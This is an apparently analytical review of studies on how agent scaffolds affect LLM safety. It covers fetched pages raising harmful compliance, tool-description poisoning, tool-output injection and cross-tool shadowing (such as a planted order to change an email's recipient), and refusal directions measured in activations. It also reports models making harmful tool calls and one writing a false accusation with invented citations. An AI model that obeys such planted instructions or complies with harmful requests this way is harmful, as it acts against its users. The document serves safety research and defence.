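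The trivia questions test whether the page loses influence as the conversation continues. The first question lowers the score by 0.11 and the second by only 0.02. Nawal and colleagues conclude that the page's influence depends on whether the fetch happens in the same turn as the request, rather than on how far back it was. That may be mostly right, but 0.11 is more than a third of the reduction from DEFER, so distance probably has some effect.

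These controls don't rule out an effect of the order of the request and the page. The request comes before the page in Agent and after it in Inline and DEFER, which have almost the same mean. Order alone could produce this pattern, even if making a tool call creates no commitment. The harmless opening exchange doesn't distinguish between the two explanations because it also leaves the request before the page.

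The order of the request and the retrieved text may matter. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, repeating the request after the tool outputs lowered refusal failures, although that also changed other things. However, *When Refusals Fail* found that random text reduced two models' performance on a harmful task more when it came after the task than before it, which would make Agent look safer. A text-only prompt with the request before the page would help settle the question. If it scored as high as Agent, order could explain the whole gap.

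### Pages that oppose the harmful act

Pages that argue against the harmful act also raised harm scores. The mean score under Agent was 2.25 with these pages, compared with 1.80 in Control, and the score was higher in seven of the eight models. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused to add a false accusation of genocide to an encyclopedia article. After fetching a fact-checking page that rebutted the accusation, it wrote the passage, with citations that weren't on the page.

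Nawal and colleagues call this the "Safe Source Paradox" and report an average increase of 25%, which is a rise of 0.45 from Control's score of 1.80. That percentage depends on the scale starting at 1, the score for a full refusal. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, Control would score 0.80 and the same answers would give an increase of 56%. The difference of 0.45 points would stay the same. Neither percentage is the share of requests that became harmful.

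The average also depends heavily on the four Qwen models, where the rise is about 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser similarly found that documents that were on the topic of a harmful question but didn't contain the answer clearly increased unsafe answers only in Qwen-2.5-7B. The problem with the confidence intervals also affects the Qwen results. The midpoints of the intervals for opposing pages average 0.26 instead of 0.45.

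A page that contains only warnings can't supply most of the harmful detail. Nawal and colleagues suggest that the detail comes from knowledge the model already has, which the page's topic activates. In cases where an opposing page had increased harm in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers didn't occur on the page. The answers were also usually closer in vocabulary to what the model wrote for the same request when it had no page and its tendency to refuse had been removed.

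GPT-4o then rewrote the opposing pages, replacing words specific to the harmful subject but keeping the argument against the act. The table shows the probability that the model's first token signals a refusal.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| Opposing page with subject words replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Off-topic page | 77% | 79% |

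This is good evidence that the page's subject matters, because the off-topic page arrived through the same kind of tool call and had much less effect. The size of the drop is less reliable. The researchers tested requests for which the opposing page had already increased harm, and selecting requests this way tends to exaggerate the difference, as it did for requests refused in chat. They also describe 50 such requests per model, but elsewhere they count only 26 and 28 in the pools they drew from.

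Replacing words on a page also controls for differences between pages, which the main comparison of stances does not. Scores rose from 2.25 with opposing pages to 2.91 with the most enabling ones, but each stance needs a different page, and those pages may also differ in length, authority or vocabulary. The 0.66 rise therefore can't be attributed to stance alone. Comparisons between Inline, DEFER and Agent avoid this problem because they use the same pages.

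### Closed models

The effects were mostly much smaller in six closed models. The table gives the differences in mean score for pages that oppose the harmful act.

| Model | Agent minus Control | Agent minus DEFER |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 and 3.7) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
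| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |

The timing effect reversed in DeepSeek-V3, which was more harmful when it fetched the page before seeing the request. The first column is positive for every model but under 0.1 for three of them. Claude's Control mean was 1.00, the lowest possible score, so adding a page could only leave it unchanged or raise it. A small positive difference for Claude is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

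The first column also excludes requests for copyrighted text, which the open-model averages include. With opposing pages, scores for these requests fell by 1.75 to 3.38 points in Claude, DeepSeek and both Gemini models. Nawal and colleagues excluded these requests because the pages typically discuss copyright enforcement instead of the requested work. That is reasonable, but if we add the requests back in proportion to their number in the benchmark, the difference becomes negative in those four models.

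The closed-model results have no Inline arm, so they can't show whether pasted text would do as much harm as a fetched page. They also come from models much weaker than the strongest of late 2026.

In all these experiments, the prompt gives the agent a page to fetch. When Nawal and colleagues supplied no address and made the tool optional, o4-mini tried to fetch a page for 1.4% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5-3B for 85.1%. To know how much harm a search tool would add, a developer therefore also needs to measure how often the model uses it for harmful requests and what pages it finds.

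## Does an identical instruction carry more weight in some parts of a scaffold than in others?

The web pages in AgentREVEAL supplied information, but text inside a scaffold can also contain instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool output.

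*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts within this ranking. Average compliance with the higher-ranked instruction was 84.6% when the system prompt conflicted with the user, and 69.6% when the user conflicted with a tool output. The two sets of tests use different instructions, so the 15-point gap may not come from the tool output itself. For example, only the first set includes limits on which topics the model may discuss, and only the second includes attempts to redirect the user's task. Isolating the effect of location requires putting the same instruction in each place.

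### One payload, several channels

*Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) uses a matched-payload design. The payload is the planted instruction, and the channel is the part of the scaffold that carries it. The study ran 98 cases on ten open-weight models, three times each, with attacks of three types:

- **Tool poisoning (50 cases):** a tool's description contains the payload, such as an order to change where the agent sends something.
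- **Tool-output injection (24 cases):** the text that a tool returns contains the payload.
- **Cross-tool shadowing (24 cases):** one tool's description orders an extra action whenever the agent does something with another tool.

Each case also has a chat version with the payload in the user's message. In the tool versions, an attack succeeds if the model makes the specified harmful tool call. In a chat without tools, a judge decides whether the model's written reply adopts the payload. The study's Safety Asymmetry Score (SAS) is the difference between the two attack success rates (ASR):

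SAS = ASR(tool channel) − ASR(chat without tools)

A positive score means that the model follows the payload more often when it arrives through the tool channel. But as in the simulated bank experiment, the chatbot can't act and the two arms use different scoring rules. A second version of the score therefore gives the chat arm the same callable tools and scores both arms by tool calls:

SAS_trust = ASR(tool channel) − ASR(chat with tools)

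This affordance-matched control reverses the result for Qwen3 Next 80B. The model followed 41.5% of payloads in the tool channel and 16.0% in a chat without tools, for a score of +25.5 points. When the chat also had callable tools, the model followed 83.7% of payloads in the user's message, and its score fell to −42.2. The first score suggests that instructions carry more weight in tool text than in the user's message, and the second suggests the opposite. DeepSeek V3's score also reversed, from +10.5 to −30.3.

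The change of scoring rule explains little of the reversal. A researcher labelled 48 chat replies by hand and found that the judge had missed 6 of the 26 successes but had not counted any failures as successes. Correcting for a similar error would raise Qwen3 Next's 16% to about 21%, far below 84%.

### Testing the rival explanations

The two chat arms and the tool arm are three of the study's six conditions. The table gives success rates for five general-purpose models and five "agent-native" models, which their developers say are built for agent work.

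| Condition | Rival explanation it tests | Agent-native | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload in the tool channel | (main condition) | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| Payload in the user's message, no tools | (main condition) | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| Payload in the user's message, tools callable | Having an action available causes the difference | 52.5% | 77.7% |
| Tools callable, no payload | Models make the harmful call anyway | 0.0% | 0.0% |
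| Payload in the system message | Models ignore the rank of a source | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Payload in a description marked as not callable (tool poisoning only) | The poisoned tool has to be callable | 25.5% | 26.3% |

No model made the harmful call when the payload was absent, so the successes in the other conditions depend on the payload. With the payload kept in the user's message, making tools callable raised success by 28 points in the agent-native models and 24 in the others.

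The last condition shows the poisoned description as catalogue text while a legitimate tool remains callable. About half of the successes remain in each group, compared with rates of 53.3% and 46.0% when the poisoned tool is callable. The model can also infer from a tool being marked as not callable that its description is probably irrelevant to the task, so the drop isn't purely an effect of the model being unable to call the tool.

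The system-message condition is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that models respond to rank in the expected direction and that tool descriptions have less authority than the system message. But the payload succeeded less often in the system message than in the user's message with tools, which is the reverse of the intended ranking. The tool channel's average of about 41% includes the tool-output cases, which rarely succeed. For tool poisoning alone, the agent-native rate is 53.3%, above the system message's 49.7%, though the system-message figure covers all three types of attack. System-message rates for each type would show whether tool descriptions rank lower.

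### What the user's message changes

Moving a payload into the user's message also changes who appears to be asking. In the study's published example of tool poisoning, the tool description orders the agent to change an email's recipient. In the chat version, the user politely asks for the same change in slightly different words. An agent that accepts the change from the user and ignores it in the tool description would have an SAS_trust of −100. That agent is behaving well, because a user is normally entitled to choose the recipient.

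A score near zero could come from a model that follows payloads everywhere or from one that ignores them everywhere. Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in risk. GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 235B both have a SAS_trust of −26.5, but GLM followed 35% of the payloads in the tool channel and Qwen followed 59%, so a developer choosing between them needs these rates more than the score.

The same applies to the study's main finding, that general-purpose models discount instructions in the tool channel more steeply than agent-native models do. The average SAS_trust is −35.8 for general-purpose models and −11.6 for agent-native models, a difference of 24.2 points. But the two groups have almost the same success rate in the tool channel. Nearly all of the difference comes from the user's message, where the general-purpose models followed the payload much more often. The result therefore doesn't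 show that agent-native models are easier to attack through tools.

The group difference is also uncertain. It is clearly above zero in the researchers' regression, which uses every run, but if each model counts as one observation, its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 50 points. Two of the five agent-native models, Qwen3 Next 80B and GLM 4.5 Air, have scores as negative as those of general-purpose models.

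The absolute rates depend on how the researchers built the cases. They also tested the ten models on 379 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned descriptions that uses authentic tools. Attack success rates ranged from 1.8% to 20.8% on MCPTox, compared with 16% to 73% on the study's own tool-poisoning cases. The models' rankings on the two sets were moderately correlated (0.62, interval 0.05 to 0.87).

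### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

Within the tool channel, payloads succeeded far more often in tool descriptions than in tool outputs, at 53.3% versus 6.7% for the agent-native models and 46.0% versus 16.7% for the others. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern, but Gemma 3 27B did not. The researchers consider this their clearest evidence because both conditions have callable tools and use the same scoring rule. They conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data.

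However, the payloads in this comparison aren't matched case by case. Each case has a tool version and a chat version, but the 50 description cases and the 24 output cases are different sets. In the published examples, the description payload changes a detail of an email the user wants to send, while the output payload adds a new action when the user has asked for a summary. The output payload is further from the user's request, so a model might resist it wherever it appeared.

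The chat arm helps check this because it puts both sets of payloads in the user's message and lets the model call tools. The rates in its rows are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Models and location of payload | Description cases | Output cases | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native, tool channel | 53.3% | 6.7% | 47 |
| Agent-native, user's message | 60.4% | 26.1% | 34 |
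| General-purpose, tool channel | 46.0% | 16.7% | 29 |
| General-purpose, user's message | 90.1% | 43.3% | 47 |

Description cases succeeded much more often than output cases even when both were in the user's message. Subtracting that difference leaves a 12-point advantage for descriptions in the agent-native models and a 17-point advantage for outputs in the general-purpose ones. This correction is imprecise, because the chat version of an output case quotes the payload as part of an email, while a description case becomes the user's own request. But it does show that the large contrast can't be attributed to location alone.

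A model reads a tool's description before it makes any call, while it is still deciding what to do, but it reads the tool's output only after calling the tool. If it never calls the tool, it never sees an instruction placed in the output, and the run counts as a failed attack even though the model had nothing to resist. An experimenter could remove this problem by starting every run from a transcript in which the tool call has already happened.

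### Matching the payload case by case

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired user tasks from AgentDojo with attack goals and added byte-identical text to either the description or the output of the same attacker-controlled tool. Across 13 models, the average attack success rate was 31.5% when the text was in the description and 37.5% when it was in the output.

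These averages combine large effects in opposite directions. Gemini 3 Flash followed the payload in 74.6% of runs when it was in the description and 8.8% when it was in the output. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 6.8% and 54.9%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, changing the location reversed which model followed the payload more often, so a developer who tests only outputs could choose the model that is more vulnerable to poisoned descriptions.

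Three models appear in both studies. The table compares their success rates, averaging Sakib and colleagues' results over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Model | Unmatched: description | Unmatched: output | Matched: description | Matched: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62% | 8% | 31% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 33% | 5% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53% | 1% | 47% | 51% |

Descriptions were a more dangerous location than outputs for all three models in the unmatched comparison, but the result was reversed in the matched comparison. This is good evidence against a general rule that models obey descriptions and treat outputs as data. The two studies use different tasks and payloads, so matching may not be the only reason for the reversal.

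The wording of a payload can suit one location better than another. Sakib and colleagues present theirs as a step to complete before using the tool, which makes more sense in a tool's description than in its output. Outputs still had higher average success, even though this wording should favour descriptions. They also found that success varied more with the combination of model and attack goal than with the combination of model and location, which is another reason to use the same set of goals when comparing locations.

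Even for one model and a matched payload, the riskier location can change between tests. Llama 3.3 70B was more vulnerable to payloads in tool outputs than in tool descriptions across all four groups of AgentDojo tasks. In a small follow-up test with simpler scenarios, the payload succeeded in 75% of the model's runs when placed in a description and 25% when placed in an output. Within AgentDojo, the location that was riskier for a model on three groups of tasks was also riskier on the fourth in 77% of cases, so earlier tests help but don't replace testing the actual application.

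How well a defence works can also depend on where the injected instruction is placed. On a set of banking tasks, repeating the user's request to the model lowered the attack success rate from 18.1% to 10.4% when the instruction was in tool outputs. When it was in tool descriptions, the rate was 54.6% with the defence and 51.1% without it. A filter that withholds tool specifications from the model stopped both attacks, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

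### Position, role and label

A channel combines several properties that could each affect how much weight an instruction carries. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separate three of them: the text's position, its chat role, and the label naming its source. They gave 14 open-weight models harmless, conflicting instructions, such as different naming styles for the same field, and kept each instruction's wording fixed.

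Position had a strong effect, but the effect depended on whether the two instructions were in the same message. When they were, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one. When the same lines were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23 to 63% of the time, and the preference varied by model family. When lines from the user, a tool and a saved memory were paired in both orders, the Qwen 3 models followed the later line in 69 to 89% of cases, while the two gpt-oss models followed the earlier and later lines about equally often.

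In an agent's prompt, the tool descriptions usually come first, then the user's request, and then any tool outputs. A model that is more influenced by later messages might therefore follow an instruction in a tool output more often than the same instruction in a description, even if the messages' roles had no effect. Neither comparison of descriptions with outputs controls for position.

To test the effect of role, Laddha and colleagues put an operator's policy first in either the real system message or a user message with the same label. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy prevailed less often in the system message in every configuration, by 6 to 49 points. Similarly, the matched-payload study found that a payload succeeded less often in the system message than in the user message. Laddha and colleagues' result doesn't isolate role, however, because these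 models' chat templates write the tool definitions into the system or developer message, so moving the policy there also puts it beside the definitions instead of after them. In formatting tasks, which have no task tools, the drop did not appear in any configuration.

Templates also affect which role a payload has when it is placed in a tool description. OpenAI (2025) specifies that gpt-oss models receive function descriptions in the developer message, and that they rank sources in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A description is therefore in a message that outranks the user's, while a tool output has the lowest rank. This may help explain why GPT-OSS 120B followed tool-poisoning payloads 25 points more often from descriptions than from the user's message. By contrast, according to Meta's *Llama 3.3* documentation, developers can put function definitions in either the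 system message or the user's message. Two studies of descriptions in Llama 3.3 could therefore place the payload in different roles.

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a statement to the context of 450 tasks and changed only a line marking its source as trusted or untrusted. The label changed the model's action in 5.4% of comparisons when the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. A competing statement marked as untrusted still reduced the model's support for the correct action about half as much as one marked as trusted.

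Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify who is speaking more by the style of the text than by its role tag. Byte-identical wording controls for content, but its style may be ordinary in one channel and out of place in another.

### Following an instruction and using information

The low success of some output injections is consistent with the previous section's finding that fetched pages made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, because the tests differ in who makes the harmful request. In AgentREVEAL, the user makes it, and the page is an authentic source with no attacker behind it, as Nawal and colleagues emphasise. An injection test instead pairs a harmless user request with a third party's text that contains the harmful one.

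A model that treats tool outputs purely as data would ignore an order planted in a web page but still use the page's facts to answer the user. If the user's request were harmful, those facts could make a harmful answer more likely or more detailed. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool outputs therefore wouldn't necessarily reduce the harm that Nawal and colleagues measured.

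## Is it what a tool description says or the format it is written in?

Tool descriptions can affect safety even when no attacker has tampered with them. Pan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. The agent's prompt added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tool specifications to the chat prompt. The researchers tested which addition affected refusals most, and then whether the specifications' effect came from their meaning or their JSON format.

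They scored each version of the prompt using the model's internal activations instead of counting refusals, so their conclusions about refusal depend on how well that score tracks actual refusals.

### Scoring requests from activations

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction:

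r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They computed this difference at every layer and several token positions, and kept the direction that best switched refusal on and off. Erasing it from the activations of 13 chat models made them refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

To find the direction for their own models, Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a dataset of tool-use scenarios. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make each one harmless with as few changes as possible, keeping the scenario and tools. They used 70% of the pairs to compute the direction and the other 120 pairs for testing. A test request's refusal score is the projection of its activation h, read at the last token of the prompt, onto the direction:

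s = h · r / ‖r‖

A higher score means that the activation lies further towards the harmful side. To measure how well the scores separate the two kinds of request, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. For m harmful and n harmless requests,

AUROC = (1/mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ w(sᵢ, sⱼ),

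where i runs over the harmful requests and j over the harmless ones. The weight w is 1 if the harmful request scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. For example, if three harmful requests score 5, 7 and 9, and three harmless ones score 2, 4 and 6, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

### Adding the parts one at a time

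Pan and colleagues computed the refusal direction once per model, from chat prompts, and used it to score every version of the prompt. The table's first column is the plain chat prompt, and each column to the right adds one part until the agent prompt is complete. The last column is a separate control.

| Model | Chat | Role description added | Instructions added | Specifications added (complete agent) | Chat padded to the agent's length |
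|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.891 | 0.740 | 0.916 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.901 | 0.894 | 0.863 | 0.786 | 0.867 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.904 |

The specifications cause the largest drop in every model. The paper gives their average effect as 0.136, but that is the whole drop from chat to the complete agent. Adding the specifications, which is the last step, causes an average drop of 0.099, about three-quarters of the total. The tool-use instructions account for most of the rest.

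These shares come from adding the components in only one order, with the specifications always last. Instructions to use tools may do little until there are tools to use, and in this order any joint effect of the instructions and specifications counts towards the specifications' share.

Three parts can be combined in eight ways, and Pan and colleagues tested four of them. *Before Retrieval Begins* divided harmful requests into a subject, a requested operation and a phrase asking for detail, then tested all eight combinations of keeping or neutralising each part. It averaged each part's effect over the four combinations of the other two, so the results don't depend on the order in which parts are changed. The operation changed the tool-call rate by 19 points, the subject by 8 and the request for detail by 7. For the agent prompt, the most useful untested combination is probably the specifications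 without the tool-use instructions.

The last column of the table controls for prompt length. Padding the chat prompt with harmless role descriptions accounts for 0.011 of Llama's total drop of 0.187 and 0.034 of Qwen's 0.115. Length is therefore not the main cause, although it could explain up to 30% of Qwen's drop.

However, the padding matches the specifications only in length, and in *When Refusals Fail* the type of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, worse with random tokens and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Role descriptions are ordinary prose, whereas tool specifications are dense and describe actions. Padding the chat with JSON that describes no tools, such as a table of past temperatures, would be a closer control.

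### Changing the format or the words

Pan and colleagues then flattened the specifications' JSON into plain text while keeping its meaning. Separately, they kept the JSON but replaced its meaningful words with pronounceable pseudowords of about the same length. An invented weather tool illustrates each change and the two combined.

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | `{"name": "check_weather", "description": "Reports the weather in a town", "parameters": {"town": {"type": "string", "description": "where to look"}}, "required": ["town"]}` |
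| Flattened | `check_weather(town)`: Reports the weather in a town. town: where to look |
| Pseudowords | `{"name": "plisk_dorvane", "description": "Thramps the dorvane ib a melk", "parameters": {"melk": {"type": "string", "description": "quib ro zant"}}, "required": ["melk"]}` |
| Flattened pseudowords | `plisk_dorvane(melk)`: Thramps the dorvane ib a melk. melk: quib ro zant |

These are the AUROCs for the complete agent prompt.

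| Specifications | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Flattened | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Pseudowords | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Flattened pseudowords | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Flattening brings the AUROC of all three models close to what it was before the specifications were added (0.891, 0.863 and 0.885). Pseudowords change it by at most 0.036. If we treat the test requests as a random sample, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03. The pseudoword changes could therefore be due to chance, but Llama's rise of 0.145 from flattening is much too large to be explained that way.

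The paper concludes that the format of the specifications causes most of the degradation. It suggests that training on tool use repeatedly pairs JSON specifications with action, so the format itself becomes a cue to act.

The AUROC could stay low with pseudowords because the JSON is still there, as the argument for format assumes, or because a prompt full of invented words makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. Testing flattened pseudowords, which has not been done, would distinguish these explanations. If JSON lowers Llama's AUROC by the same 0.145 whether or not the words mean anything, flattened pseudowords would score about 0.92. If they scored about 0.78, format would make no difference without meaningful words, and the nonsense itself would be the likelier cause of the low score.

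Flattening may change the information the model gets about the tools, even when it keeps the original words. In the paper's weather example, the flattened text explains what each argument means, while the JSON version gives only the argument's type. If other conversions also added explanations, part of the improvement could come from the extra content.

Flattening could also make it less clear that the model can call the tools. The researchers read the activation before the model writes anything, when the prompt is its only source of information about the tools. JSON in the usual place for tool definitions signals that the tools are callable, whereas a plain list might look like documentation. The paper doesn't specify where in the prompt the flattened text goes. Putting both formats in the same place, with the same sentence stating that the tools are callable, would remove this confound.

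*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) provides independent evidence that the structure of a specification can prompt a model to act. It found that models often call a tool that is no use for a request if details in the request fit the tool's parameters. This kind of structure is different from JSON syntax, though. If this fit caused the drop in AUROC, pseudowords should have helped more than flattening, because they hide which details would fit the parameters, while flattening keeps the parameter list. Instead, flattening helped more.

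### Separating harmful requests is not the same as refusing them

A low AUROC can mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, or that it distinguishes them along a different direction. When Pan and colleagues computed a new direction from Llama's agent prompts, the AUROC on those prompts rose from 0.740 to 0.834. About half of the original drop from 0.927 to 0.740 (0.094) therefore arises because the chat direction no longer fits agent prompts. The other half (0.093) remains even with the new direction.

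The researchers used the chat direction for all their comparisons because a new direction for each prompt could hide the shifts they wanted to measure. This makes the prompts comparable, but flattening might then raise the AUROC partly by making the prompt look more like chat. That can't fully explain the Llama result, because flattened specifications score 0.885 with the chat direction, 0.051 higher than the original specifications score with their own direction. At least a third of Llama's improvement probably reflects better separation. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figures for Qwen and Mistral.

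Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight models and found that a model can separate harmful from harmless requests well and still rarely refuse the harmful ones. A direction computed from tool prompts separated those prompts with an AUROC of 0.892 in Llama-3.1-8B, yet the model refused only 9.6% of harmful requests when asked to act. Qwen3-32B had the highest AUROC of the eight (0.921) and refused 29.5%, while gpt-oss-20b had the lowest (0.735) and refused 79.4%.

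This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5, and that harmful requests score 6 to 8 and harmless ones 1 to 3. If adding tools lowers every score by 4, the AUROC is still 1, but the model no longer refuses anything. Raising the threshold from 5 to 9 would have the same effect. Rodríguez and colleagues' results fit a higher threshold better than lower scores, because models refused less often with tools than in chat at similar harm scores. The difference was largest for requests with the lowest harm scores.

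The labels used to compute the refusal direction add to the problem. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the last token of a request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt cluster by whether the model accepts it. Pan and colleagues used the second position, which suits a study of refusal, but they computed their direction from harmful and harmless requests, not from refused and accepted ones. Llama answered 42% of the harmful requests in chat, so its "refusal" direction also reflects many requests that it didn't refuse. Comparing refused with answered harmful requests would give a direction closer to refusal, and Llama's chat runs contain plenty of both.

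There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including safety refusals and replies that a request is incomplete. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of these directions raised refusals in a similar way but changed how the model refused. A lower score along one direction could therefore partly reflect a change in the kind of refusal.

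### A behavioural test of the two formats

Pan and colleagues also compared how models behave with each format. They steered Llama's activations against the effect of the JSON format and built a safeguard called SafeKeep. In SafeKeep, the model first reads the request with flattened specifications and answers whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If it answers yes, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a refusal. If not, the request goes to the ordinary agent with the original JSON. A control called SafeJudge works the same way but shows the JSON during the safety judgment too.

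They tested both on 176 harmful requests from AgentHarm and 176 similar harmless ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published refusal rates and overall accuracies.

| Model | Harmful refused, JSON | Harmful refused, flattened | Harmless handled correctly, JSON | Harmless handled correctly, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 72.2% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.9% | 73.3% | 97% | 94% |
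| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 70.5% | 79.5% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.4% | 57.4% | 57% | 87% |

Flattening the specifications raised the average refusal rate from 45.0% to 70.6%, but Llama accounts for much of the increase. The other three models' average rose by only 12 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 mini refused fewer harmful requests after flattening.

The results for harmless requests strengthen the case for flattening. With JSON, GPT-5.4 mini mishandled 43% of harmless requests, presumably because it judged many of them unsafe. Flattening reduced this to 13%, a much larger change than its 9-point loss on harmful requests. In all four models, flattening also widened the gap between the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests mishandled, by 10 to 52 points. So the format affects how well these models distinguish harmful from harmless requests, not only how strict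 they are.

Results on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, support the same conclusion. InjecAgent plants malicious instructions in tool outputs and measures how often the attacks succeed among model responses that software can parse as valid. With Gemini, the simpler attacks succeeded 32.8% of the time when the safety judgment used JSON and 0.4% when it used flattened text. GPT-5.4 mini resisted every attack in both formats, so its results can't show a difference between them.

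Llama's 66-point rise in refusals may have a simpler cause. With JSON in the prompt, the model might reply with a tool call when the safeguard asks for a yes or no. It would then fail to flag the request because it didn't answer the question, even if it could recognise the harm. Reporting how many judgments were neither yes nor no would show how often this happened.

The comparison also tests a separate safety judgment rather than the agent's own decision to refuse. A more direct experiment would put the flattened specifications in Llama's agent prompt, let it call tools by writing a line of plain text, and compare its refusal rate with the original rates of 58% and 3%.

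## What does activation patching add to controls on the input?

Pan and colleagues changed the prompt and then read the model's activations. Activation patching changes the activations directly while keeping the prompt fixed. This can test whether tools lower refusal by weakening a particular internal signal, which input controls can't do on their own. But patching picks up any difference between the two prompts being compared. If a chat prompt and a tool prompt also differ in wording, patching alone can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools.

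### How a patch works

The standard procedure described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts with two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

1. Run the model on the first prompt, the donor, and store one activation, such as the output of layer 20 at the last token.
2. Run the model on the second prompt, the recipient, and record its output.
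3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the same activation with the stored one. The later layers continue from the altered state.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the recipient's towards the donor's.

These two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch shows where the model processes the landmark. If the donor prompt were an Italian sentence about the same landmark, the patch would show where it processes the language instead.

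The usual measure uses logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For an agent, m could be the logit of a token that begins a refusal minus the logit of one that opens a tool call. Then

recovery = (m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient).

If m is 3 for the chat prompt, −2 for the tool prompt and 1 after the patch, the patch recovers 60% of the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because a rise of 2 in a logit can add 1 or 40 percentage points to a probability, depending on the starting probability. A patch that only damages the model can also raise the logit difference by weakening the recipient's original answer, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

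A whole-state patch replaces every number in the activation. A patch along one direction changes only the activation's projection onto that direction. With r̂ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1,

h_patched = h_tool + [(h_chat − h_tool) · r̂] r̂.

The result has the refusal score of the chat run and is otherwise identical to the tool run's activation.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

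Copying an activation from a refusing run into a complying one tests whether that activation is enough to restore refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether refusal depends on the activation being replaced. The two tests can give different answers. If a model refuses only when components A and B both detect harm, restoring A alone does not bring refusal back, because B is still off, but breaking either one stops the refusal. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings refusal back and breaking one has no effect.

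A successful restoration shows that patching the component is one way to control the behaviour. It doesn't show that this component is the only one that could do so, because, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, other pathways may be equally sufficient.

### Resetting the refusal signal in a tool run

Gupta and colleagues patched a single activation direction to investigate why models made unsafe tool calls. For each model, they took 300 harmful prompts with tools and reset the refusal projection at one layer to its value on the matching chat prompt. The table shows what happened to the previously unsafe calls. The second column gives the AUROC for predicting unsafe calls from a low refusal projection before patching.

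| Model | AUROC | Unsafe before patch | Unsafe calls that reverted | Reverted to a safe call | Reverted to no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 50% | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 32% | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 0.77 | 12% | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 13% | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 61% | 13% | 3% | 9% |

In every model, most calls that reverted did so because the model stopped calling tools, not because it made a safer call. Llama's refusal signal was the best predictor of unsafe calls, but resetting it had the least effect.

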